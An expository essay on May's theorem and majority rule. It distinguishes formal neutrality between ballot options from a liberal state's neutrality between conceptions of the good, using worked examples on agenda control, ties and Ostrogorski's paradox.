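# Neutrality in May's theorem and neutrality between conceptions of the good

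## Two meanings of neutrality

Writers on politics call both voting rules and states neutral. A voting rule is neutral if it gives neither option on the ballot an advantage over the other. A state is neutral if it does not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. The first sense comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into decisions. The second comes from liberal political philosophy and has been debated there since the 1970s. People most easily confuse the two when discussing majority rule, because it is neutral in the first sense and democracies use it to settle disputes between citizens who want to live in different ways.

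### Majority rule

Simple majority rule is a method for choosing between two options, such as two candidates, two designs for a bridge, or a bill and its rejection. Everyone votes for one option, and the one with more votes wins. If the votes are equal, the result is a tie. With three or more options, one can get more votes than any other without getting more than half, but this can't happen with two options and no abstentions.

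The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts a vote for the first option as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, then adds up the votes. The first option wins if the total is above zero, the second wins if it is below zero, and a total of zero is a tie. If two voters prefer the first option and one prefers the second, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the first option wins.

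A complete list of how everyone votes is a *profile*. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight profiles, from all three on one side to all three on the other. In social choice theory, a voting rule assigns a result to every profile. Majority rule is one example, and a dictatorship, under which the result is always whatever voter number one wants, is another. With three possible results for each of the eight profiles (a win for either option or a tie), there are 6,561 possible rules, most of them absurd. Theorists narrow the field by setting conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet, such as neutrality.

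When there are more than two options, a profile contains each voter's ranking of all of them. The teaching text *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses "anonymous profile" for a count of how many voters hold each ranking, with no record of which voters they are. "Seventy-five for, twenty-five against" is an anonymous profile, and it is enough to determine the result under majority rule.

The phrase "majority rule" can also refer to a principle in democratic theory. In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, Wodak (2024) distinguishes the decision rule, which is only a table of the kind just described, from the principle that, roughly, the majority of voters should control how they are governed. Waldron's version, in *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, is that when people disagree about a decision someone has to make in the name of them all, the fairest course is for everyone to vote and for the option with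 the most supporters to win. Such a principle needs an argument, because the table alone cannot establish it. In *Five to Four* (2014), Waldron lists the usual arguments, which are that majority decision is efficient, that it tends to find the best answer, and that it respects people's political equality. Neutrality matters mainly to the argument from equality.

Doubting majority rule is also different from doubting democracy. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) defines democracy as a group's decisions responding appropriately to its members' expressed wishes, and political equality as each member having an equal influence, or an equal chance of influence, over those decisions. On these definitions, a group could have both without always letting the larger side win. Saunders doesn't object to using the word "democracy" to mean majority rule, but then it would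 be an open question whether democracy was worth having.

### Neutral rules

*Formal neutrality* means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Majority rule has this property. When everyone switches, each +1 becomes −1 and each −1 becomes +1, so a total of +20 becomes −20 and the other option wins. A tie stays a tie. The calculation doesn't depend on what the two options are.

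Rules that lack formal neutrality often protect the *status quo*, the arrangement that stays in force if no proposal passes. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the example of a rule that requires three fifths of the votes for any new spending. In a legislature of 100 members with this rule, a spending proposal fails if 55 members support it. If every member then switched sides, 45 would support it and it would still fail. The rule is not neutral, because reversing every vote does not reverse the result. It still treats the members alike, since each has one vote of equal weight, but it favors the status quo, which needs only 41 votes to survive, over new spending, which needs 60 to pass.

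People sometimes want a rule to give one option an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence is a good reason to make conviction harder to reach than acquittal. Calling a rule "not neutral" in the formal sense therefore only describes it, and a critic who means it as a complaint has to explain why the two options deserved equal treatment.

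Formal neutrality is well known largely because of a theorem by May. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies neutrality, equal treatment of voters and two further conditions. Defenders of majority rule have relied on the result ever since. Part of its appeal surely comes from the names of the conditions, since few people want to defend a biased rule.

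### Neutral states

A *conception of the good* is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. It may be religious or secular, and the person may have worked it out in detail or hardly put it into words. One person thinks the best life is one of prayer. Another lives for music and would not want to grow old in a town without a concert hall, even a prosperous one.

*Substantive neutrality* is the demand that the state not favour one conception of the good over another. *Justice and human good* describes it as an extension of religious toleration, on the reasoning that the state should be neutral about the good life in general for the same reasons it should be neutral about religion. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted government policy to be "neutral on the question of the good life." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*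 lists Dworkin, Bruce Ackerman, Charles Larmore and John Rawls as supporters, in works from 1978 to 1993. Perfectionists oppose the idea, holding that some ways of living are better than others and that the state may promote the better ones.

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten wrote that neutrality between conceptions of the good had been briefly ascendant in the 1970s and 1980s, but that even liberals were now close to a consensus against it. Patten disagreed with them and tried to repair the idea. Part of the trouble is that "favour" is vague, even when applied to an established church, which looks like the clearest case of a state taking sides. Legislators might establish a church without believing its teaching, because they expect this to make citizens more willing to accept the state's authority. Whether they have favoured a religion depends on whether the test is the policy's purpose,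 its effects, or the help it gives to one religion and withholds from the rest.

Voting rules and states are both called neutral because each is pictured as a third party that backs neither of two rivals, like the country Patten mentions that stays neutral in a quarrel between two others. For a voting rule, the rivals are the options on one ballot, while for a state they are ways of life, which people hold for decades and bring to every vote.

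The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, Su (2019) sets out the case for majority rule and restates May's condition as the principle that the political system should favour no one's choice or judgment. This is a reasonable description of a rule under which reversing all the votes reverses the result, but it applies equally well to a state that is even-handed between believers and atheists, which is a much larger demand.

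Does formal neutrality give a voting rule any substantive neutrality? If it does, a liberal who wants the state to keep out of disputes about the good life can cite May's theorem as a reason to want majority rule. If it does not, majority rule could satisfy all of May's conditions and still put the state on the same side of such a dispute year after year.

Dworkin does not seem to have thought that state neutrality leads to majority rule. Waldron reports that in *Justice for Hedgehogs* Dworkin could not see the point of majority decision and denied that it gives any legitimacy to the option the majority supports. This is weak evidence that the step from one kind of neutrality to the other is not obvious, even to someone with a strong interest in taking it. Dworkin's reasons may have had nothing to do with neutrality, which had become less prominent in his thought since the 1970s.

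### The economizers and the aesthetes

The political philosopher Peter Jones illustrated the question with an example in 1983, which Saunders adapted in 2010. A society contains two groups. The economizers care only about material possessions and will give up other values for efficiency. The aesthetes care about beauty and the natural environment and are willing to pay for them. Three quarters of the people are economizers and one quarter are aesthetes, or 75 and 25 in a town of 100 voters.

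The town has four decisions to make. Saunders gives pollution controls, street cleaning and tree planting as examples, and the fourth might be whether to repair an old fountain in the square. Each decision is between a cheap option and a more attractive one. Each time, the 75 economizers vote for the cheap option and the 25 aesthetes vote against it, so the total is 75 − 25 = 50 in favour of saving money. The economizers win all four votes.

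Nobody has cheated, and the clerk has counted every ballot correctly. An aesthete's ballot weighs exactly as much as an economizer's, and neither option had an advantage before the voting started. Majority rule is also formally neutral here, as it is everywhere. If all 100 voters switched sides on tree planting, the town would get its trees by 75 votes to 25. This may not comfort the aesthetes, because the switch is hypothetical and the economizers are not going to start caring about trees. The town actually faces the same profile in all four votes.

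The example is a good test of the question partly because the groups differ over what is worth having. They could agree on the price of a row of lime trees and still vote as they do. If they disagreed only about the price, they could settle the matter by checking the figures, without appeal to any conception of the good. All four results favour thrift over the aesthetes' conception. The aesthetes can complain about this without making the perfectionist claim that the town has chosen the worse way of living. They can grant that thrift is a respectable thing to care about and object only that it prevails in every vote.

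The other feature is that the division never changes. In most real electorates the lines of disagreement cross, so people who lose on street cleaning may win on schools, and Saunders notes that majority rule is generally thought easiest to defend under those conditions. In the example, the aesthetes are a *persistent minority*, a group that loses nearly every vote because the same division keeps coming back. This is a fairly drastic simplification, but it lets us examine the rule separately from the pattern of opinion, since the rule is as even-handed in this town as in any other.

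The aesthetes need not be asking to win as often as the economizers do. If the town tossed a coin over each decision, or the groups took turns, the aesthetes could expect to get their way in two cases out of four. Saunders thinks this would also be unfair, because they are only a quarter of the population. Winning one decision in four would match their numbers, but majority rule gives them none, and would still give them none if there were forty decisions instead of four, or if they were 49 of the 100 instead of 25.

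A pure proceduralist, in Su's terms, would defend majority rule by saying that the town treated its citizens as equals when it gave each of them an equal vote and let the majority decide. On this view, being outnumbered four times in a row is bad luck for the aesthetes and doesn't show that anyone wronged them.

A critic would say that the aesthetes knew all four results before anyone voted, so asking them to accept the procedure is like proposing to settle a disagreement with a biased coin, to use Saunders's comparison. On this view, giving people equal votes is not enough to make them equals if the same quarter of the town can never expect its votes to change anything.

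## May's theorem: its conditions, proof and limits

Nobody in the town of economizers and aesthetes disputes that majority rule treats the two options equally. May's theorem makthe stronger claim that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions, one of which is formal neutrality. How much this proves depends on the exact wording of the conditions and on which steps of the proof use neutrality.

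### The four conditions

The mathematician Kenneth May described a vote between two options, x and y, in numbers. Each voter i has a number Dᵢ, which is 1 if the voter prefers x, −1 if the voter prefers y, and 0 if the voter is indifferent. The result D takes the same three values: 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins, and 0 for a tie. A *group decision function* f turns the list of votes into a result:

D = f(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ)

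Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes N(1), N(0) and N(−1) for the numbers of voters of each kind. Simple majority decision is the function D that gives 1 when N(1) > N(−1), 0 when the two are equal, and −1 when N(1) < N(−1). If x is planting trees, the town has N(1) = 25 and N(−1) = 75, so D = −1 and the town does not plant them.

May required f to be *decisive*, meaning that it gives exactly one result, possibly a tie, for every possible list of votes. Li (2022), in *Formalizing May's Theorem*, points out that this is the definition of a function, which is why many later statements of the theorem have only three conditions.

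*Anonymity* means that reordering the voters makes no difference. For every permutation j of the voters,

f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(Dⱼ₍₁₎, …, Dⱼ₍ₙ₎)

The result can then depend only on how many people voted each way.

*Formal neutrality* is the condition that

f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ)

In these symbols, switching sides means changing sign, and indifferent voters stay at 0. *May's Theorem* (Saunders 2005) quotes May's own statement that swapping the labels of the two options makes no difference to the outcome. This is the same condition, though it sounds like the opposite. Suppose the clerk swaps the labels on the ballots, so that "x" now means leaving the street bare. Every 1 becomes −1 and every −1 becomes 1. D changes sign too, and the street stays bare, as before.

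*Positive responsiveness* requires that if D is 0 or 1 and one voter moves towards x (from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1) while nobody else changes, D must then be 1. A single voter can therefore break any tie. May stated the condition only for moves towards x, but neutrality implies the same for moves towards y.

The case of three voters who all take a side shows how much each condition contributes. There are 6,561 possible rules. Anonymity leaves 81, because a rule then needs a result for only four tallies: 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3. Neutrality leaves nine, because the result at 3–0 settles the result at 0–3, and the result at 2–1 settles the one at 1–2. The nine include majority rule, a rule that makes the smaller side win every time, and a rule that always declares a tie. Positive responsiveness, the only one of May's conditions that makes getting more votes an advantage, excludes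 everything except majority rule.

### The proof

Majority rule meets the conditions. It gives one result for every profile. Swapping two ballots doesn't change the counts, reversing every vote reverses the sign of N(1) − N(−1), and a voter's move towards x increases that difference.

The harder part is to show that no rule other than majority rule meets May's conditions. If a function f meets them, then by anonymity its result depends only on the number of votes of each kind.

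The first case is equal numbers, say 40 voters for x, 40 for y and 20 indifferent. Suppose x won. If the x and y voters switched sides, then by neutrality y would win. But the totals would be the same, so by anonymity x would still win. Since f gives only one result, x cannot win with equal numbers. Neither can y, by the same argument, so the result is a tie.

Now suppose x leads by one, with 41 votes to 40 and 19 people indifferent. If one of the 41 became indifferent, the votes would be equal and the result would be a tie. When that voter returns to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner. If x leads by two and one supporter became indifferent, x would lead by one, which we have just shown is a win, and x still wins when the supporter returns. The same step covers every larger lead, so the proof is by induction on N(1) − N(−1).

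In the remaining profiles, y is ahead. Reversing every vote in such a profile puts x ahead, so x wins. By neutrality, y must have won before the reversal. So f agrees with majority rule on every profile.

May's proof uses neutrality twice, to show that equal numbers give a tie and to carry the result for x over to y. The induction, which shows that x wins whenever it leads, does not use it. If neutrality is dropped and 100 people vote with no abstentions, anonymity still means that only the number of votes for x matters. By positive responsiveness, y wins up to some number of votes for x, the next number may give a tie, and x wins at every higher number. The cutoff can be anywhere, which makes 203 possible rules. Under one of them, x wins with a single vote, and under another it needs all 100. Positive responsiveness even permits two rules that ignore the votes, one under which x always wins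 and one under which y always wins. Neutrality's only contribution here is to fix the cutoff in the middle, with a tie at 50, which excludes the other 202 rules.

The step from a tie to a lead of one needs a profile with equal numbers on both sides, which is impossible when 101 voters all take a side. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit 2023) gives a proof that also covers this case. Suppose that y won or tied with 50 votes against 51 for x. By anonymity and neutrality, x would also win or tie whenever x had 50 votes and y had 51. Now let one of x's 51 supporters switch to y. By positive responsiveness, y wins outright. But x now has 50 votes against 51, so x should win or tie, which is a contradiction. This version uses neutrality in the main step as well as in the tie and the mirror case.

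Li proved the theorem in Coq, a program for verifying proofs, and believed this was the first such proof, although Gammie had started on a more general version in *May's Theorem* in October 2008. The mathematics is not in doubt, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions.

### Dropping one condition

May also showed that none of the conditions follows from the other three, since for each one there is a rule that violates it but satisfies the rest. This table lists the rules Hansen gives.

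| Condition the rule fails | Rule | A case that shows the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Majority rule, except that with equal numbers both options win | At 50–50 the rule gives two results, 1 and −1 |
| Anonymity | Majority rule, but voter 1 has two votes | Voter 1 wins against a single opponent, and if the two swap ballots the result changes |
| Formal neutrality | x wins with more than twice as many votes as y, ties with exactly twice as many, and otherwise loses | x loses with 60 votes to 40, and loses again if everyone switches |
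| Positive responsiveness | An option wins if everyone votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie | 98–2 is a tie, and so is 99–1 |

In a second paper, in 1953, May proved that the conditions are "completely independent". As Gammie explains, this means that however we divide them into two groups, some rule satisfies every condition in one group and none in the other. Dictatorship, for example, is decisive and neutral but fails anonymity and positive responsiveness. It fails positive responsiveness because, when the dictator is indifferent, the result is a tie however the others vote. A critic can therefore reject any combination of the conditions and keep the rest without contradiction.

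Of May's conditions, Saunders found positive responsiveness the hardest to accept. If the two sides are tied among millions of voters, many of them indifferent, one person who stops being indifferent decides the result for everybody. Saunders doubted that numbers alone should settle a conflict between 1,000 people and 1,001.

A weaker condition, *monotonicity*, requires only that an option that wins or ties does not lose when a voter moves towards it. If monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness, majority rule is no longer the only rule that meets the conditions. Grossi (2021) states in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that when every voter takes a side, every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule is a quota rule. Under a quota rule, an option wins if it gets at least q votes, where q is more than half the number of voters, and the vote is a tie if neither option gets that many. With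 100 voters, q can be anything from 51, which is majority rule, to 101, which makes every vote a tie.

Some of these quota rules require a supermajority and are still formally neutral. If q is 67, then 60 votes for x produce a tie, and so do 60 votes for y. The usual supermajority rule, under which a proposal fails if it falls short, is not neutral because it takes this quota rule and settles every tie in favour of the status quo.

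### Ties

May's framework allows a tie as a result, but a town has to either plant the trees or leave the street bare. When an even number of voters all take a side, no rule that always names one winner can be both anonymous and neutral. Suppose there are two voters, Ann votes for x and Bob for y, and the rule names x. If both switch their votes, then by neutrality the rule must name y. But the new profile is the old one with Ann's and Bob's ballots exchanged, so by anonymity the rule must still name x. An even split among 100 voters leads to the same contradiction.

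Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, cite a generalization by the economist Hervé Moulin. If the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding 1 but allowing repeats, an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a tie in some cases. With two options, this happens when the number of voters is even. With three, it happens when the number of voters is divisible by three. Some ties are also unavoidable when six voters choose among five options, because 2 + 3 = 5, but not when seven voters do, because the only divisor of 7 other than 1 is 7 itself.

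The case of three voters and three options works like that of Ann and Bob. Suppose the voters' rankings, from best to worst, are x y z, y z x and z x y, and that x wins. Now rename x as y, y as z and z as x. By neutrality, y now wins. But the renamed rankings are y z x, z x y and x y z, which are the same three rankings held by different voters, so by anonymity x still wins.

Real assemblies therefore have to give something up, and they differ in what they choose:

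- The United States Constitution gives the Vice President a vote in the Senate only when the senators are equally divided. This gives up anonymity, since one person's vote counts only on special occasions and is then decisive.
- In the House of Representatives a motion with equal votes on both sides fails. This gives up neutrality, because an even split always favours the status quo. The Supreme Court does something similar when it divides four to four, and leaves the lower court's judgment in place.
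- The Speaker of the British House of Commons has a casting vote, which is a departure from anonymity. By convention, however, the Speaker uses it to allow further debate or else to avoid creating a majority for change, so in practice the departure is mostly from neutrality.
- In January 2018 election officials in Virginia drew a name from a bowl after a tied election for the state's House of Delegates. Drawing lots treats voters and candidates alike, but the votes no longer determine the result, as May's function requires. Saunders lists several democratic theorists, including Robert Dahl, who recommend lots for tied votes.

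A body with an odd number of members avoids ties as long as nobody is absent or abstains. In large electorates, ties are too rare to matter much. If ten people voted by tossing coins, they would split evenly about a quarter of the time, while 100,000 people would do so in about one election in 400.

### More than two options

May thought the restriction to two options was a very minor limitation, because once we know what the group prefers in each pair, we can build up its choices from any larger set. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes, objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Majority preferences can fail this condition. If three voters rank the options x y z, y z x and z x y, two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Majority rule then settles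 each pair but doesn't determine which of the three options to choose.

Arrow added that with more than two options many methods satisfy May's conditions. They include *plurality rule*, under which the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which adds up each option's ranks. So the theorem's most striking feature, that only one rule satisfies the conditions, is limited to choices between two options.

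A third option also raises the question of whether the same rule should govern every pair. *Neutrality across pairs* requires that it should. This condition is stronger than formal neutrality, which compares a vote on x and y only with the reverse vote on x and y. In the version by the economist Amartya Sen that Gammie uses, if each voter ranks x against y in one profile exactly as that voter ranks z against w in another, then the group must rank x against y in the first profile as it ranks z against w in the second. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* includes the same idea in its definition of neutrality, which says that the group's ranking of a pair depends only on the pattern of voters' preferences over that pair, and not on what the options are called.

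A town's voting rules could be neutral between the two sides of each question without being neutral across pairs of options. Suppose the town decides about street trees by simple majority and about religious holidays by a quota rule, with a tie unless one side gets 67 votes out of 100. Reversing all the votes reverses the result on either subject, so both rules are formally neutral. But 60 votes would win on trees and only tie on holidays, so the town's rules are not neutral across pairs. This might suit people who think some subjects call for more caution but do not want to favour either side.

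Neutrality across pairs also requires more than symmetry. If z and w are the same options as x and y, the condition implies that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, which Arrow called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This prevents a rule from taking account of where voters place a third option, even when that might indicate how much they care. Writers easily substitute this stronger condition for formal neutrality. Saunders, checking in 2005 that majority rule meets May's condition, observed that the same pattern of votes on another issue would give the same result. This is true of majority rule, which has both properties, but it describes neutrality across pairs rather than formal neutrality.

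Several theorists have tried to recover a unique rule for more than two options, with different results. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, suppose that each ballot records one vote for one option, as in elections to the British and American legislatures. They extend May's conditions to any number of options and prove that only plurality rule satisfies them. The argument resembles the one for 51 votes against 50. Let x have 40 votes, y 35 and z 25, and suppose y won. If we exchange x and y on every ballot, neutrality requires x to win with 35 votes against 40 for y. But moving five voters from x to y in the original profile gives the same tally, and positive responsiveness then requires y to be the only winner, which is a contradiction.

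Goodin and List do not defend the single-vote ballot itself. If the 25 voters for z in the example all prefer y to x, y would beat x by 60 votes to 40, but the ballots would not show this. Part of the uniqueness comes from the design of the ballot. If voters can instead approve as many options as they like, a similar argument leads to approval voting, under which the option with the most approvals wins.

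Horan, Osborne and Sanver keep full rankings and add a requirement of consistency: removing an option that was not chosen should not change the choice. Many methods that meet May's conditions fail this one. Take seven voters with these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | y x z |
| 2 | x z y |
| 1 | x y z |
| 1 | z y x |

If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, x wins with 9 points, against 8 for y and 4 for z. If z, which came last, is removed, y wins, because four of the seven voters prefer y to x. The same reversal happens under any points system in which a higher place always earns more, because x and y have three first places each and x has more second places.

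With the consistency requirement and a slightly adapted form of positive responsiveness, Horan and colleagues get a unique rule, but only for profiles in which one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The rule chooses that option, known as the *Condorcet winner*. When they allow only slightly more profiles, with at least three voters and three options, no rule meets all the conditions. The result is a natural extension of May's theorem, but it does not cover the cycles that Arrow's objection was about.

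Holliday and Pacuit narrow down the possible winners in a cycle by adding other conditions. One is that adding a voter who ranks an option first should never make that option lose. Another limits *spoilers*, losing candidates whose presence keeps a rival from winning. Together with some more technical conditions, these imply that the winner of any three-option election must be among the options that the *minimax* method selects. Minimax chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If x beats y by 10 votes, y beats z by 8 and z beats x by 6, then x wins because its worst defeat, by 6 votes, is the smallest of the three. Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge that other sets of conditions single out other methods, including the Borda count and plurality rule, and leave open which set is best.

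### What kind of result this is

May's theorem characterizes majority rule by listing properties that no other rule for two options has in combination. Democratic theorists often also use it as an argument for majority rule, and Goodin and List note that Dahl made it the second of four justifications. Saunders objected in 2010 that the theorem cannot strictly be such an argument, though it can be a step in one. The argument also needs a reason to want each of the conditions, and the existence of rival characterizations for three options suggests that most of the argument lies in giving those reasons. We could also characterize the Borda count by a list of conditions, but that alone would not oblige anyone to use it.

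Some of the conditions need little defence. Few people want a procedure that sometimes gives no result, and Saunders thought decisiveness relatively uncontroversial because a dispute that politics leaves unsettled may turn violent. Equality between voters plausibly requires anonymity, but *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) shows that a weaker form of anonymity, which still gives voters equal roles, allows many more rules.

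The usual defence of neutrality is that a rule without it favours some option before anyone votes. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* gives the example of favouring the status quo, and treats neutrality as a natural requirement in elections because it forbids discrimination between candidates. This defence is convincing for candidates, who can each claim to deserve the same chance, but less so for constitutional amendments or, because of the presumption of innocence, for verdicts. Goodin and List accordingly defend May's conditions only for ordinary elections, and allow that some jury decisions and referendums may call for a bias towards one option.

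May seems to have agreed. According to Saunders, May acknowledges in a footnote on the page that introduces neutrality (page 681, note 7) that we may prefer to violate it and entrench certain constitutional rights. The constitutional example may be Saunders's addition, since Saunders had written in 2005 that May said nothing about entrenched constitutions except that they depart from simple majority rule. Either way, people who want a two-thirds threshold for amending a bill of rights can accept the whole proof.

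## What neutrality between alternatives ignores: the agenda and the content of the options

A constitution that protects some rights from ordinary votes limits which questions can go on the ballot. May's theorem does not help decide what those limits should be, because its conditions apply only once there are two options to vote on, and they govern only how the votes determine the result. They do not cover who chose the options, whether people vote on them one at a time or in packages, or what the options are about.

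### The order of the votes

Suppose a council of three has a vacant plot of land and could turn it into a garden, a playground or a car park.

| Councillor | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | garden | playground | car park |
| Bob | playground | car park | garden |
| Carol | car park | garden | playground |

The council prefers the garden to the playground, the playground to the car park, and the car park to the garden, each by two votes to one. This is a *cycle*, the pattern behind Arrow's objection to May. The council has to choose one option, so the chair holds a vote between two of them and then a vote between the winner and the third.

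| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden or playground | garden | garden or car park | car park |
| playground or car park | playground | playground or garden | garden |
| car park or garden | car park | car park or playground | playground |

In the table, the option that the chair holds back until the final vote always wins, so a chair who wants the car park only has to schedule it last. This happens even though each vote is a simple majority vote between two options and meets all of May's conditions.

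Although every vote is neutral, the procedure as a whole is not neutral between the three options. With rankings like these, any anonymous and neutral rule must produce a tie, whereas the chair's procedure always produces one winner.

The councillors may see what the chair is doing. If the car park comes last, Ann can work out that the garden would lose to it in the second vote, so she votes for the playground in the first, and it goes on to beat the car park. But the chair can still get any of the three options by setting the agenda with this reasoning in mind. If everyone reasons like Ann, holding back the car park produces the playground, holding back the garden produces the car park, and holding back the playground produces the garden.

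A cycle can even lead to an option that every voter ranks below another on the list. Suppose we add a car park half the size at the same price, which every councillor ranks just below the full-size one. This gives a profile from *Complexities of Majority Voting*. The chair first puts the playground against the full-size car park, and the playground wins. The garden then beats the playground, and the small car park beats the garden, with Bob and Carol in favour. After three majority votes, the council ends up with the small car park, though all three councillors prefer the full-size one.

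Control over the ballot can matter even when majority preferences contain no cycle. Say five residents want to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand pounds on a festival, and each prefers whichever amount is closer to their own. A majority would choose 20 over any other single amount. But suppose the organizer can make only one proposal, and there will be no festival if it fails. The organizer can then propose 38. The resident who wants 20 votes for it, because 38 is 18 away from 20 and 0 is 20 away, and it passes by three votes to two.

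### Voting on issues and voting on platforms

The way questions are grouped can change the result, as can their order. In this example, five voters face three issues, each with a side X and a side Y. Two parties compete for their votes, one taking side X on every issue and the other taking side Y. Each voter cares equally about the three issues and supports the party they agree with on more of them.

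| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | Y | X |
| B | X | Y | X | X |
| C | Y | X | X | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

If the voters decide the issues one by one, Y wins all three. If they choose between the parties, X wins and carries out the less popular policy on every issue. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 and named it Ostrogorski's paradox, after a Russian writer who was critical of political parties. Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* retells their example, which has the same structure. One group, 40 percent of the voters, agrees with the Red Party on everything. The other three groups each agree with the Black Party on two of the three issues and vote for it.

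All four votes in the table meet May's conditions. They are votes on different questions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the answers to the three small questions over the answer to the large one. The case for separate votes is that the voters get the more popular policy on each issue. But A, B and C, who are a majority, would each lose on two issues out of three, a result known as Anscombe's paradox. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that this is less strange than it sounds, because a different majority wins each issue. The outcome of the party vote also depends on the assumption that voters care equally about the three issues. If A cared more about issue 3 than about the other two together, A would vote for party Y, and Y would win all four votes.

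The table can also describe an election in five districts, where each row is a district and its three entries are the votes of its three voters. Party Y gets 9 of the 15 votes, but party X wins three of the five districts. *Complexities of Majority Voting* lists the British general election of 1951 and the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 as real examples.

Ostrogorski's paradox always involves a cycle. Suppose XXX is the platform that takes side X on all three issues. YXX beats XXX because they differ only on issue 1, where Y is more popular. For the same reason, YYX beats YXX and YYY beats YYX. But XXX beats YYY. When voters' opinions on each issue don't depend on what happens with the others, only the platform made up of the majority positions could beat all the rest, and here it loses to its opposite. With three issues there are only eight platforms, so it is easy to check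 whether any of them beats the majority platform. With thirty issues there are over a billion. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves that deciding whether an unbeatable platform exists is co-NP-hard in general, so we shouldn't expect a method that is quick in every case.

Voting on one issue at a time is also risky. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* (2010) studies voters who know each other's preferences and vote strategically on a sequence of yes-or-no issues. For some preference profiles, the final combination of decisions is near the bottom of every voter's ranking, and changing the order of the issues does not completely prevent such results.

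None of this would help the aesthetes in the town of 75 economizers. The same 75 people want the cheap option in all four decisions, so they would win in any order and also win a single vote on the whole package. Anscombe's paradox could not occur there either. It requires more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, so more than a quarter of all individual votes must be on the losing side. That is impossible when the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote, as they do in the town.

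### Are majority decisions arbitrary?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used the theory of cycles and agendas to argue that the results of democratic votes are arbitrary and meaningless. Mackie (2009) sets out the steps of this argument in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*. Any rule that compares options in pairs can produce cycles, and in a cycle the result depends on the order of the votes, which someone may control. People can also vote strategically, so their votes may not show what they want. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. So even if a result did reflect the voters' wishes, we could not know it. Riker thought elections were still useful for removing officials, but saw no sense in which the voters' decision to remove someone could be correct.

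Mackie's reply is mostly empirical. Older estimates of how often cycles occur assumed that every possible ranking is equally common, which is the assumption that makes cycles most likely. If preferences depart even slightly from that assumption, cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows. Mackie reports that studies of large electorates find cycles absent or trivial, and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the cycles that Riker's school claimed to find in legislatures. The usual voting rules disagree in contrived examples but tend to agree when researchers apply them to real voters' preferences.

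Mackie also argues that strategic voting makes results less chaotic. In theory, a sequence of majority votes can lead to an extreme policy, but voters who look ahead should end up in the *uncovered set*. An option is outside this set if some other option beats it and everything it beats. The set is usually a small region near the centre of opinion. It correctly predicted 93 percent of the majority decisions in a collection of earlier voting experiments.

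Some democrats had accepted Riker's picture and argued that it counted in democracy's favour. Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help to keep a democracy stable, because people who lose on an issue can hope to win on it later. Mackie objects that if cycles let any minority win, they also let extremists win against the wishes of most people, and if the results stay near the centre, hardly any minority will go from losing to winning.

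Mackie seems right that "arbitrary and meaningless" is far too strong, but the evidence for his view is weaker when the decision is how to divide money. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) observes that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when everyone only wants a larger share, because two people out of three can always gain at the expense of the third. Mackie concedes that the uncovered set is then about as large as the whole range of voters' positions, although some legislatures avoid the problem by giving nearly everyone a share.

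The festival problem is different because it involves no cycle. Mackie's remedy for agenda control, equal access to the agenda, would work there. Any resident could propose 20 thousand pounds, and that proposal would win. But equal access is an additional requirement on democratic procedure. A group could let only the organizer make proposals and still satisfy the conditions of May's theorem in every vote.

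### Neutrality as a limit on information

Equal access to the agenda would let people put anything to a vote, including whether their neighbours may hold religious services. Whether a majority should settle such a question depends on what the options are about, which is information a neutral rule may not use. Sen calls neutrality "a somewhat flattering name for what is after all only an informational restriction." He means neutrality across pairs of options, under which the same rule applies to every subject.

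Suppose Ann has £80 while Bob and Carol have £10 each. Someone proposes taking £20 from Ann and giving £10 to each of the others. If everyone votes in their own interest, the proposal passes by two votes to one. Now suppose Ann has £10 while Bob and Carol have £45 each, and the proposal is to take £8 from Ann and give £4 to each of the others. This also passes by two votes to one. The first proposal reduces inequality and the second increases it, but the votes are the same, so a rule that is neutral across pairs can't accept one and reject the other.

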